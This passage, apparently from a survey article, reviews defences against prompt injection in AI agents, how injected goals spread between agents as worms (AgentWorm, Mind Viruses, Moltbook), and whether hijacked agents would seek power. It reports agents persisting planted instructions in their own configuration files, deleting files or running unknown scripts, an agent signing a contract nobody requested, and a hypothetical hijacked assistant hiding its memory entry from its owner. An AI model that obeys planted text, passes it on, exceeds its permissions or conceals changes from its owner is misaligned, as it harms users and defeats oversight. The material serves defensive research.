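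AgentSys, Wen and colleagues' 2026 design, keeps CaMeL's idea of a separate reader but has no fixed plan. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies which fields the result should contain, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker model reads the raw result and returns those fields, and the software discards everything else the worker read. The main agent can use those fields to decide its next step, which CaMeL's planner can't do. If a worker tries to call another tool that could change something, a validator must approve the call. The validator receives the user's request and the list of earlier calls but none of the outside text. If it rejects the call, another model goes through the outside text and removes anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

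Attacks on AgentSys succeeded 0.78% of the time, and it completed 64.36% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent. Wen and colleagues attribute the gain to a shorter context that keeps the model focused. Most of the protection came from separating the readers. With the validator and the text-cleaning model removed, attacks still succeeded only 2.19% of the time, though the agent completed 56.10% of tasks. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL used more than seven times as many.

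The barrier around the main agent still has gaps. A field for a name can hold any text, including an instruction. The software also accepts any answer in the right data format, even if it contains fields that weren't requested. Wen and colleagues tried to exploit this by planting text that told the worker to add extra fields. That attack succeeded 1.43% of the time, and an attack automatically revised by a second model succeeded 2.06% of the time. In the banking tasks, where a successful attack may cost money, the automated attack succeeded 6.94% of the time.

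### Checking each action against the request

AttriGuard and AgentVisor let the main agent read outside content as usual, then check each action it proposes. Both are based on the idea that an action serving the user should make sense from the user's request, whereas a hijacked action depends on the planted text.

AttriGuard tests this by running each step twice. The second run uses the same request and record of past actions, but another model has rewritten the outside content to make it less commanding. That model turns code-like structures into plain sentences and changes a line such as "You should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting. If the second run doesn't propose an equivalent tool call, AttriGuard blocks the original one.

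He, Zhu and colleagues define the quantity they would like to measure as the control effect of the outside content on a call $c$:

$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes the call at step $t$ after reading the original content, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability if the content still supplied facts but no longer steered the agent. If a call to forward an invoice has a probability of 90% with the original email and 1% with the neutral version, the control effect is about 4.5. For a call that the user asked for, with probabilities of 95% and 90%, it is about 0.05. Providers of closed models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the agent still proposes the call in the second run.

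No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard in the main tests. With AttriGuard, the agent completed 67.39% of tasks on Gemini, compared with 57.61% without it, and 54.35% on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 59.78%. A defence that blocks tool calls shouldn't make an agent more capable, so the gain on Gemini may be due to chance or to an extra instruction the researchers gave the agent about grouping its calls.

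In AgentVisor, described by Ying and colleagues, a second model audits each tool call without seeing the raw outside content. It checks whether the developer's instructions permit the tool, whether the call's purpose follows from the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. The last check targets altered parameters. When a call fails a check, the auditor returns the reason and the agent gets one chance to revise the call. In one test under indirect attack, the agent completed 66.67% of users' tasks with this chance to revise and 13.33% without it.

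The revised call then runs without a second audit, which seems risky. The published procedure leaves the retrieved content out of the revision step, so the attacker's text should have less influence there. But the auditor and the revising agent both see short summaries of earlier tool results, which could include some of that text.

Ying and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 0.65% and an average utility loss of 1.45%. That average appears to combine a 2.9-point loss in tests where the user was the attacker with no loss on AgentDojo's clean tasks.

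The table compares results on AgentDojo. The models and attacks differ, so the useful comparison is within each cell, which gives the result without the defence and then with it. AgentVisor's attack figures are for the strongest fixed attack, and the attack figures on Gemini are averages over four attacks.

| Defence and model | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed, no attack | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
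|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% → 0% | 63.54% → 29.97% | Not tried in this retest |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% → 0% | 57.61% → 38.04% | Not tried in this retest |
| IPIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% → 3.43% | 57.61% → 73.91% | Not tried in this retest |
| AgentSys, GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% → 0.78% | 63.54% → 64.36% | 2.06% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% → 0% | 57.61% → 67.39% | 6.56% |
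| AgentVisor, GPT-4o | 45.14% → 0.69% | 85% → 85% | 0%, hand-written attacks only |

### How hard the attackers tried

The last column shouldn't be used to pick the best defence, because the attacks used in the tests differed so much in strength. AgentVisor's zero was measured against hand-written text that told the agent to ignore the security check. Its developers didn't test it against automated attacks that improve after each failure, like those in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

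He, Zhu and colleagues gave AttriGuard a much harder test, using an adapted version of the search method from Nasr's study. They told the attacking model how the defence works and gave it 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attack succeeded in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. Allowing 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes. The same attacker beat three rival defences on Gemini in 29.51% to 81.97% of cases, even though fixed attacks had rarely or never worked against them. With only 61 cases, though, the attack's true success rate against AttriGuard on Gemini could plausibly be from about 3% to 16%. These tests also used AttriGuard's stricter setting, under which the agent completed slightly fewer tasks in a separate test than under the setting used for the main results.

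This attacker also seems to have been weaker than Nasr's. It succeeded in 24.59% of cases against Meta SecAlign, compared with 96% in Nasr's study. The studies used different task samples and budgets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a stronger attacker would probably do better against AttriGuard too.

Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. Instead of giving a command, the attacker could just mention that more information was available there. Visiting the site then looked like a reasonable part of the user's task, so the call survived the second run. He, Zhu and colleagues consider this case ambiguous, since a user who asks for research does want the agent to visit websites.

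When an agent visits a website, the address it requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site, and the page can contain further instructions. IPIGuard allows extra read-only calls, and the validator in AgentSys doesn't check read-only calls, so both could have trouble with a tool that fetches web pages. A read-only label means that a tool won't change the user's files, but the tool may still send data out. For its example of a travel assistant, Meta suggests letting the agent open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, and none that it has put together itself.

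Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, point out that many defences protect one component, while an attack can pass from the input to a tool and on to stored memory and connected services. AgentDojo reveals little about such attacks because it scores single tasks. An agent could pass every test in the table and still save a planted preference that takes effect a month later. Developers could require the same check for writing to memory as for sending an email.

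### Human approval

When software can't tell whether the user wanted an action, it can ask the user to approve it. A person who sees a draft message addressed to a stranger can stop it even if the model is completely fooled. The software has to ask before it acts, unlike Manus, which warned its owner about an attacker's program only after running it. The person also needs to see the actual recipient and content, because a hijacked agent's summary of the action could be misleading.

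Requiring approval for one action doesn't control everything the agent does beforehand. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. If someone must approve each reply, the agent can't send one on its own, but it has already read the records and may have another way to disclose them. The guide suggests that companies work out the most consequential thing an agent can complete before it needs another independent decision.

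People may also approve requests without reading them. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. Its owner would see a malicious request about once a year, after roughly 10,000 harmless ones, and most people would probably have stopped reading carefully by then. The danger is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Meta lists users blindly confirming a warning as one way its rule can fail, without giving figures.

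Some bad actions would get past a careful reader. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice-processing agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The company allows payments to that vendor, and the amount is within the limit. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Here the agent makes the mistake by itself, but an attacker could plausibly cause the same mistake with a fake renewal notice. A manager who sees a familiar vendor and an ordinary amount may well approve it.

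OpenAI proposes letting routine invoices through and requiring approval for any new commitment. He, Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that AttriGuard could ask the user about suspicious calls instead of blocking them. Users should pay more attention if they are asked fewer questions, but this works only if the software asks about the right actions. AttriGuard wouldn't have asked about the website visits that defeated it, because it judged them to be part of the task.

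Products are moving towards asking users for approval less often. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode", a setting that spares users many permission requests, the default in its coding agent Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team plans. Meta acknowledges that human approval is poorly suited to agents that work in the background, and is researching agents that would supervise other agents. This would avoid relying on tired users, but an attacker might fool the supervising model, although one that never sees the outside content is harder to reach.

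### Narrow tasks and open-ended agents

The most restrictive designs work best when the steps of a job are known in advance. An agent can plan how to send the amount on an invoice to an accountant without reading the invoice. A request to "deal with whatever came in this morning" is hard to plan this way because the right actions depend on what the messages say. Wen and colleagues concede that even AgentSys may struggle with exploratory tasks, since the main agent has to name the information it wants before it knows what is there.

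Checks on individual actions have the same problem. If a user asks an agent to complete a shared to-do list, anyone who can edit the list can give the agent work. He, Zhu and colleagues left such delegated cases out of their tests, as Russinovich did. Much of a personal agent's appeal is its freedom to act on what it finds, and firms that compete on their agents' abilities have an obvious reason to keep that freedom.

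Many agents have far more permission than their tasks need. Comet opened Gmail and OpenClaw ran an attacker's code after their users had asked only for summaries. A summary requires neither sending mail nor running programs, so the users would have lost nothing if those abilities had been removed during the task. Security specialists use the term "least privilege" for giving a program only the access its current job requires.

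OpenAI's guide applies the idea to a coding agent that has to fix a bug. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it can't deploy the change. If planted text tells it to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test, the repository's rules block both. At worst, the agent wastes time or proposes something harmful. The guide also recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task, which would make a stolen key much less useful to an attacker.

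Someone still has to decide what access each task needs. If the agent decides after reading the email, the attacker can influence the decision. If users have to decide every time, they will get used to approving requests without thinking. Developers could set narrow defaults for common jobs such as summarising, and ask the user only when a job needs more access. Open-ended jobs would remain as risky as before, but a person who only wants their mail summarised wouldn't have to take the same risk as one who wants an agent to answer it.

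## How an injected goal spreads from one agent to others

Agents increasingly read what other agents write. One person's assistant drafts an email that another person's assistant summarises, coding agents leave notes for each other, and some agents post on social networks built for them. An attacker can exploit this by planting text that gets each agent that reads it to pass it on.

An agent that reads the attacker's text may adopt the instruction or goal in it. If it does, it writes the text, or its own version of it, into a message, file or post. Another agent reads that, and the cycle repeats without further work by the attacker. Security specialists call a program that spreads this way a worm. Here, only text moves from agent to agent, not the models' weights.

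Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi first demonstrated this kind of spread in 2024 with Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm. They attacked AI email assistants under laboratory conditions. These assistants store incoming mail and look up relevant messages when drafting a reply. If an assistant looks up a message containing the planted text, it may copy the text into its reply, which the recipient's assistant then stores. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Morris II's test environment as a toy sandbox and say the spread stops once the assistant no longer retrieves the poisoned message. They were presenting their own worm as an advance on Morris II, so they had a reason to stress Morris II's limits.

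### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues first published their worm in March 2026. They ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one machine. The copies shared no files and could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. The researchers infected the first agent by putting the worm in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.

In one run, the infected agent, Alice, welcomed a newcomer called Bob and asked it to finish setting up by adding some steps to its own AGENTS.md. Bob added them and ran the command they contained. When an agent called Carol joined about a minute later, Bob sent it the same steps. In its recorded reasoning, Bob treated the request as ordinary administration, and nothing there resembled a model giving in to a jailbreak.

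An infected agent could spread the worm by sharing a link to a page with the worm's instructions, recommending a malicious skill, or pasting the instructions into the chat. The worm carried a command to collect information about the computer, waste its computing power, or fetch further orders from a web address.

A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the worm in AGENTS.md, carried out the command after a restart, and then included the worm in its answer to a harmless request in a new chat. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of route, command and model, or 2,250 in all, and the worm succeeded in 63%. The success rate was 84% for Minimax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5.

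This is partly because the infected agent could try each victim up to three times, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt. On the first attempt alone, the worm succeeded 62% of the time against Minimax and 22% against Kimi.

The third stage shows that the victim sent the worm, but not that the next agent adopted it. Zhang and colleagues tested adoption separately with 90 chains of agents, stopping each chain after five hops.

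| Route | What the agent passes on | Trials that succeeded, five models | Average chain, out of 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | A link | 51% | 4.1 |
| Skill | A recommendation | 82% | 4.8 |
| Chat message | The instructions themselves | 55% | 3.0 |

Links and skills carry the same content however many agents pass them on. Pasted instructions pass through a model each time, and they became vaguer as they spread. A coordinator's directive turned into a peer's suggestion, which later agents found easier to ignore.

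The chain results probably overstate how well the worm spreads, because the researchers appear to have run them only on Minimax, the model that complied most. The 82% for skills may not reflect any decision by the victims to install something, since the paper lists "pre-installed skill packages" among the parts of the experiment that the researchers scripted. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that 1,184 malicious skills were found in OpenClaw's marketplace, but that count doesn't show whether agents would install one because another agent recommended it.

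The testbed also leaves out most of the activity in a real group chat. Other messages would compete for the agent's attention, and a person might ask why Alice was telling newcomers to edit their settings. Some owners change the default settings, and some messaging platforms shorten or block long messages. Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop outside the laboratory. The worm isn't specific to OpenClaw, though. When Zhang and colleagues adapted it to Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework with a scanner for malicious skills, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Minimax.

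### Persuading an agent to adopt a goal

The assistants in Morris II didn't need to be convinced, because their software stored and retrieved the planted text word for word. AgentWorm needs an agent's cooperation, but only for what looks like a setup step. An agent that adopts a goal can explain it in its own words, answer another agent's doubts and work out for itself what the goal requires. A filter that searches for a known piece of text would miss most of this. But persuasion can fail, and the message can change each time an agent retells it.

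*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, tested whether goals can spread by persuasion. The paper uses "mind virus" to mean any idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on.

In their first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers infected one by hand, giving it a system prompt that contained the goal and the drive to spread it. This agent could only send messages to the others. An outsider would have to hijack the first agent by injection, and the researchers didn't test that step.

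The researchers tried four ideologies. Two of them, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly benign. The other two were the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans. Because it is hard to predict which wording will spread, they had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the prompts over several generations and kept those that spread best.

Another model scored each agent's memory file, where the agent kept notes for its future self, from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored a 3, meaning the file clearly advocated the ideology. This is a fairly strict test of what an agent writes down, but it doesn't measure whether the agent would act on the ideology in another setting.

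Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales, began writing code to translate whale calls and planned to contact researchers, though they had no email access. The goal of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some of the Gemini agents dropped their coding tasks, wrote manifestos into shared files and talked about "purging" teammates who hadn't joined. Harmful actions were rarer than the talk, and an agent went as far as sending a request to the cloud system it ran on in only one of 20 trials.

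The infected agent in these tests could message everyone and keep repeating itself. When the researchers let it contact only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest, the goals spread much less.

### What survives when the context is cleared

To spread to thousands of agents, an injected goal has to outlast the conversation in which each agent receives it. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with a chain of agents that met in pairs. Each agent worked on its own computer and had ten turns to act or talk. The software then erased the conversation and kept only the files, and any newly infected agents went on to meet fresh ones. One of the files, SOUL.md, holds an agent's personality and basic instructions. The software loads it into the system prompt of every session, as OpenClaw does.

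Some ideologies lasted through ten such meetings, but others lost their original content as agents kept passing them on. A message about AI rights turned into a "Chain of Minds", in which each agent promised to treat the next one as real but had no particular view on rights. A message about American dominance ended up as advice on the importance of x86 processors and Linux. The agents were evidently willing to pass on a message, but they softened it or merged it with the helpful personality already in their files. An attacker who started such a chain might therefore widely spread a goal that no longer served any purpose.

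The payloads that avoided this contained an instruction for each agent to copy the text exactly. So the most successful attempts at persuasion relied on copying, and they needed persuasion mainly to get the next agent to accept the text.

The researchers also tested payloads designed to make agents take a specific action. One placed a cryptocurrency advertisement in a text file, another secretly changed how the agent's programming tools marked files, a third deleted a user's files, and a fourth ran an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash agents, generally by making the action look useful or meaningful. A payload for stealing secrets never spread on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

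Agents that saved the payload in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The rate was 17% for agents that saved it in another file, mostly because they never mentioned it. A planted goal therefore spreads much more often if agents can rewrite the instructions they load every time.

### Which agents are susceptible

Harmful payloads generally spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted both kinds. Even when the researchers wrote a payload into Sonnet 4.6's own SOUL.md, the model refused, deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant. General ability is a poor predictor of resistance. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action payloads as the much smaller Haiku.

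Agents with nothing to do, or with an empty SOUL.md, were the easiest to infect. Agents with tasks spread the payloads less because they tended to focus on their project files and fail to pass the message on, not because they were more suspicious. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them noticeably more distrustful of what they heard.

Many of the successful payloads were oddly full of talk about resonance, consciousness, nodes and memories that must not be lost. These themes were about as common in payloads that Kimi K2.5 had just written as in those that survived selection, so they mostly reflect how language models imagine such a text rather than what makes an idea contagious among models. Removing them reduced spread on average, particularly for the harmful ideologies, but the researchers also found payloads that spread well without them.

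### When an infection grows

Whether a worm takes off depends on how many further agents each infected agent infects. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, $R$, and for agents it is roughly

$$R = c \times s \times p$$

Here $c$ is the number of agents an infected agent contacts before someone cleans it up or it stops spreading the text, $s$ is the share of those agents that are susceptible, and $p$ is the chance that a contact infects a susceptible agent.

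Suppose an infected agent contacts 20 others, 30% of which are susceptible. If the chance of transmission is 10%, $R$ is $20 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. Ten infected agents then infect about six more, those six infect about four, and the worm dies out. Each initial infection leads to an average of 2.5 infections, counting itself. If the chance of transmission is 25%, $R$ is 1.5. Ten infected agents then infect 15, and the tenth round brings nearly 580 new infections, provided there are enough agents left to infect. A worm with an $R$ of 1.5 can still die out early by chance. If the contacts are independent, this happens about 40% of the time when the worm starts with a single agent.

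Researchers have measured only part of this formula, and only in laboratories. The success rates in the two studies estimate transmission under favourable conditions. At the 55% that Papadopoulos and colleagues found for agents with an infected SOUL.md, a worm needs fewer than two contacts per agent to grow, and at 17% it needs about six. These rates already include agents that resisted, so multiplying them by a separate share of susceptible agents would partly count the same resistance twice. That share matters more for the wider population, where agents run on different models and settings, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

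Zhang and colleagues guess that each infected agent meets five others in every cycle of interaction. Multiplying this by their success rates, they get 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle for agents running Minimax and 2.0 for Kimi. Assuming also that owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, they project that the worm would settle at 95% to 97% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. If owners cleaned up half of the infected agents each cycle, it would still persist in 37% to 58%.

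These projections follow from the paper's assumptions and aren't forecasts. They assume every agent is equally likely to meet any other, but real agents probably talk mostly to the same few, which may already be infected. In the paper's model, the worm dies out if each agent meets only one other per cycle and owners clean up half the infections.

Persistence greatly increases the number of contacts an infected agent makes. Zhang and colleagues ran 90 trials in which they restarted infected agents five times, and no agent removed the worm from its file. An agent that meets one new agent a week makes about 20 contacts if its owner takes five months to notice the infection.

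### Defences against spread

A defence doesn't have to stop every infection to stop a worm. It only has to bring $R$ below 1.

Restricting the commands an agent can run doesn't always stop a worm from spreading. When Zhang and colleagues limited agents to a short list of harmless commands, none of the worm's commands ran. But 75% of victims still saved the worm and 70% passed it on, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool. An agent infected this way carries the worm without doing anything its owner would notice.

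Running all the agent's tools in a sandbox worked much better. The agent could write only to a temporary copy of AGENTS.md, which disappeared at the end of the session, and no infection survived. But a sandboxed agent also can't make lasting changes that its owner wants. Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for public OpenClaw configuration files, and none of the 82 they could read turned the sandbox on. Only some of these files came from working agents, and people who publish their settings may not be typical, but the result suggests that few owners will use this kind of protection unless it is the default.

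A warning in the system prompt is a simpler defense. Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote a short paragraph in one attempt and added it to SOUL.md. In it, they warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. The action payloads then stopped spreading completely. In many cases, the warned agent even persuaded the infected one to clean its own files.

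The researchers then tried to get past the warning by running their search for another 15 generations and testing more than 150 payloads. The model rewriting the payloads could read how each attempt had failed. No payload got further than one agent, and only one got that far. It spread about 5% of the time and did not openly mention passing anything on.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, Haiku 4.5, and a modest search. The researchers didn't give the search any known jailbreaks, which might get a model to disregard its system prompt. Human attackers also beat automated search in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, so a person might do better here.

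Warnings did much less against AgentWorm. General advice to be careful lowered its success rate from 65% to 55% on four models. The strictest warning, which barred agents from ever changing their own files because of a message, web page or skill, lowered it to 37%. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the studies used different models and routes. A plausible reason is that the warnings against AgentWorm described suspicious sources, whereas the other study's warning described the request itself. An attacker can disguise a source, but a self-propagating message usually has to include a request to pass something on.

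Influence can also spread between agents without a request to pass a message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues in which harmless conversations with specially chosen words shifted other agents' preferences for certain animals. Warning agents about chain letters wouldn't prevent this kind of spread.

Cleaning up is harder than with an ordinary injection because infected contacts can reinfect an agent after its owner resets it. The owner may have to reset most of the agents at once, or add a warning to each one after cleaning it.

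### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is the closest thing to a public test of how injected goals spread between agents. Many of its members run on OpenClaw and, by default, check the site every 30 minutes. Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Riegler and Gautam, covers 19,802 posts from the site's first days. It identifies 506 posts (2.6%) with hidden instructions for AI readers. One account wrote 60 of them, nearly all identical, asking agents to upvote a post and follow another account.

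Other estimates are higher. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* puts the share of injection attempts at about 10%. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) classifies 18.4% of 39,026 posts as likely to prompt action, but its word list would also match plenty of honest advice. The mix of posts on the site also changed over time, so the figures may all be accurate for what each study measured.

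None of them shows that an agent obeyed. Riegler and Gautam conclude that the manipulation techniques are effective, but a count of posts can't establish that. The attempts also did not arise among the agents themselves. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that the most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour".

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that researchers published posts with a harmless link and recorded visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in under a week. In earlier tests on the researchers' own agents, the agents largely ignored simple injections. Posts that told an interesting story or discussed how agents work were much more effective. The number of hijacked agents is uncertain, since an address isn't necessarily one agent and an agent that opens a link may only be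 browsing. The write-up's conclusion refers to "hundreds" of active agents.

Some agents also published variations of Zenity's posts, a first sign of spread. To check for further spread, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, filtered the remaining 700,000 or so posts by keyword, and used a model to pick out attempts to spread something like a mind virus. That left about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors.

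In the clearest attempt, agents were asked to post in a certain forum, save the request in memory and append it to everything they wrote there. Seven accounts posting in sync, probably run by one person, produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. A worm with an $R$ well below 1 behaves this way. New infections appear as long as someone keeps supplying the text, but they don't cause enough further infections to sustain the spread.

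Crustafarianism, a mock religion for agents, lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. Its installation command overwrote an agent's SOUL.md, but fewer than ten posts containing that command came from other agents. The joke was also popular with people, who may have told their agents to join in.

The researchers conclude that probably no mind virus succeeded on Moltbook in that period. Their keyword search could have missed a subtle one, and it didn't cover later months, private messages or networks inside companies. But their experiments also suggest that it is hard for a mind virus to spread on the site. In a copy of Moltbook, they searched for a payload that would spread through posts alone and found none. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and agents trusted it less. They got moderate spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents only by adding an installation script that overwrote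 SOUL.md directly, so that ordinary software did the copying.

Attackers on Moltbook had little need for a worm, since anyone with a few accounts can put a post in front of many agents directly. In a company's internal network, by contrast, most agents may never read anything from outside, and the one that can approve payments might take instructions only from other agents. To reach that agent, an attacker would have to get the agents that read the company's mail to pass a goal along.

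## Whether an injected goal makes an agent seek power

Most hijackings that researchers have demonstrated end with the agent sending an email or running a program. An injected goal could also lead an agent to seek power that its owner never approved. This can happen in three ways.

An attacker can order an agent to seek power by telling it to collect credentials, copy itself or recruit other agents. The attacker can also ask for something else, such as a rival company's price list, and the agent may decide on its own that it needs an administrator's password to get it. Or the goal may change as agents pass it on, until they are spreading a goal that no longer serves the attacker or anyone else.

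*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that differ from what people intended. Seeking power on an attacker's orders is misuse, even though the agent belongs to someone else. If the agent takes a password nobody told it to take, the case is harder to classify, because a person set the goal but not the means. If the injected goal drifts, the case starts as misuse and ends up much closer to misalignment.

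Whether an injected goal makes an agent seek power depends on whether the agent obeys the attacker and is capable enough. If the attacker wants something other than power-seeking, it also depends on whether the agent has a reason to seek power.

### Why different goals might lead to power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to acquire the same means. Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom listed five such means, repeated in *The Veto Variable* (2026): self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the standard illustrations. A machine can't fetch the coffee after it has been destroyed, and a machine whose goal is to have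 as many paperclips as possible will probably end up with fewer if someone changes that goal. Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that an agent can behave this way without a survival instinct, as long as it has a goal, tools and some awareness of the situation.

Suppose an attacker has planted a standing goal in an assistant's memory, to forward every invoice it sees. Even without further instructions from the attacker, an assistant that planned far enough ahead would have a reason to stop its owner from finding the memory entry, because it can pursue the goal only while the entry exists. It would also have a reason to seek access to a second mailbox, where it could find more invoices.

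Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put this kind of reasoning on a mathematical footing in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their theorems before criticising them. They describe an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A reward that is $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 cares about the distant future almost as much as the next step. They define the power of a state $s$ as

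$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts in $s$ when the rewards are $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can influence only what comes next. $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the agent's average ability to do well across possible goals.

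Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, keeping more options open is optimal for at least as many goals as keeping fewer. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or stay on and settle permanently in any one of three others. If the four states have different rewards, the agent will choose the state with the highest. If those rewards are assigned to the states at random, shutdown has the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so the agent stays on three quarters of the time. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

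Tarsney's version is more general because it doesn't assume that rewards arrive step by step. His agent chooses between positions, each of which lets it bring about certain probability distributions over outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and something more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to take the more powerful position. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly take it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

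### What the proofs leave open

Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one ability often means giving up another. In an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, an agent faces four possible outcomes and can have one of two powers. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving equal chances of the other three, or raise any one outcome's chance to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. If the agent dislikes only one outcome, it should choose the first power, which gives it a 100% chance of an outcome it likes, compared with 83% under the second. If it likes only one outcome, it should choose the second, which gives it a 50% chance of that outcome, compared with 33% under the first. Neither power is greater for agents in general, so the theory can't predict the choice without some information about the goal.

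Tarsney thinks the theory is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. The theory may be relatively uninformative about a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and even the strongest agent can't hope to control everything. A hijacked email assistant is clearly in the second situation.

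Thorstad objects that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also thinks shuffling the rewards reveals little about an agent that someone has actually trained. When a person would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, that preference isn't just luck.

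Thorstad also shows that the theorem's implications depend heavily on how one counts states. If the single shutdown state is replaced by a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as states in which it counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there. The danger then seems easy to remove. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

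The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that agents may well be biased towards keeping their options open. But such an agent might not want power over people. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. His objections are much weaker against the more modest claim that a hijacked agent might use a password it shouldn't have. Injection also changes the argument about random goals, because attackers choose the goals and the theorems can't be used to predict their choices. Thorstad expects even imperfect training to steer a capable system away from the worst goals, but an attacker chooses the injected goal after training and can deliberately pick one for which more access is useful.

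His point about the bank still applies, because an injected goal doesn't erase what the model learned in training. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. It refused. This is some evidence that a model applies limits that its instructions leave out, although GPT-4o was only answering a question and the proposal was plainly monstrous. AgentWorm's victims, by contrast, accepted a harmful change that looked like routine setup.

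### A borrowed goal with a deadline

The theorems are about agents that follow the best possible plan. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such theories mainly address reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by maximising a reward. A language model that has read a planted instruction may have no long-term plan, and its task may end within hours.

A deadline weakens the case for seeking power, even if the agent plans perfectly. Suppose a hijacked agent can copy ten records an hour for an attacker, and could double that rate by spending three hours getting into another account. With five hours left, it would copy 50 records if it started right away and 40 if it sought the extra access first. With ten hours left, it would copy 100 if it started right away and 140 with the extra access. Seeking access yields more records only if more than six hours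 remain. If the attempt also carried a 40% chance that someone would notice and stop the agent before it copied anything, it would yield more records on average only if more than 18 hours remained.

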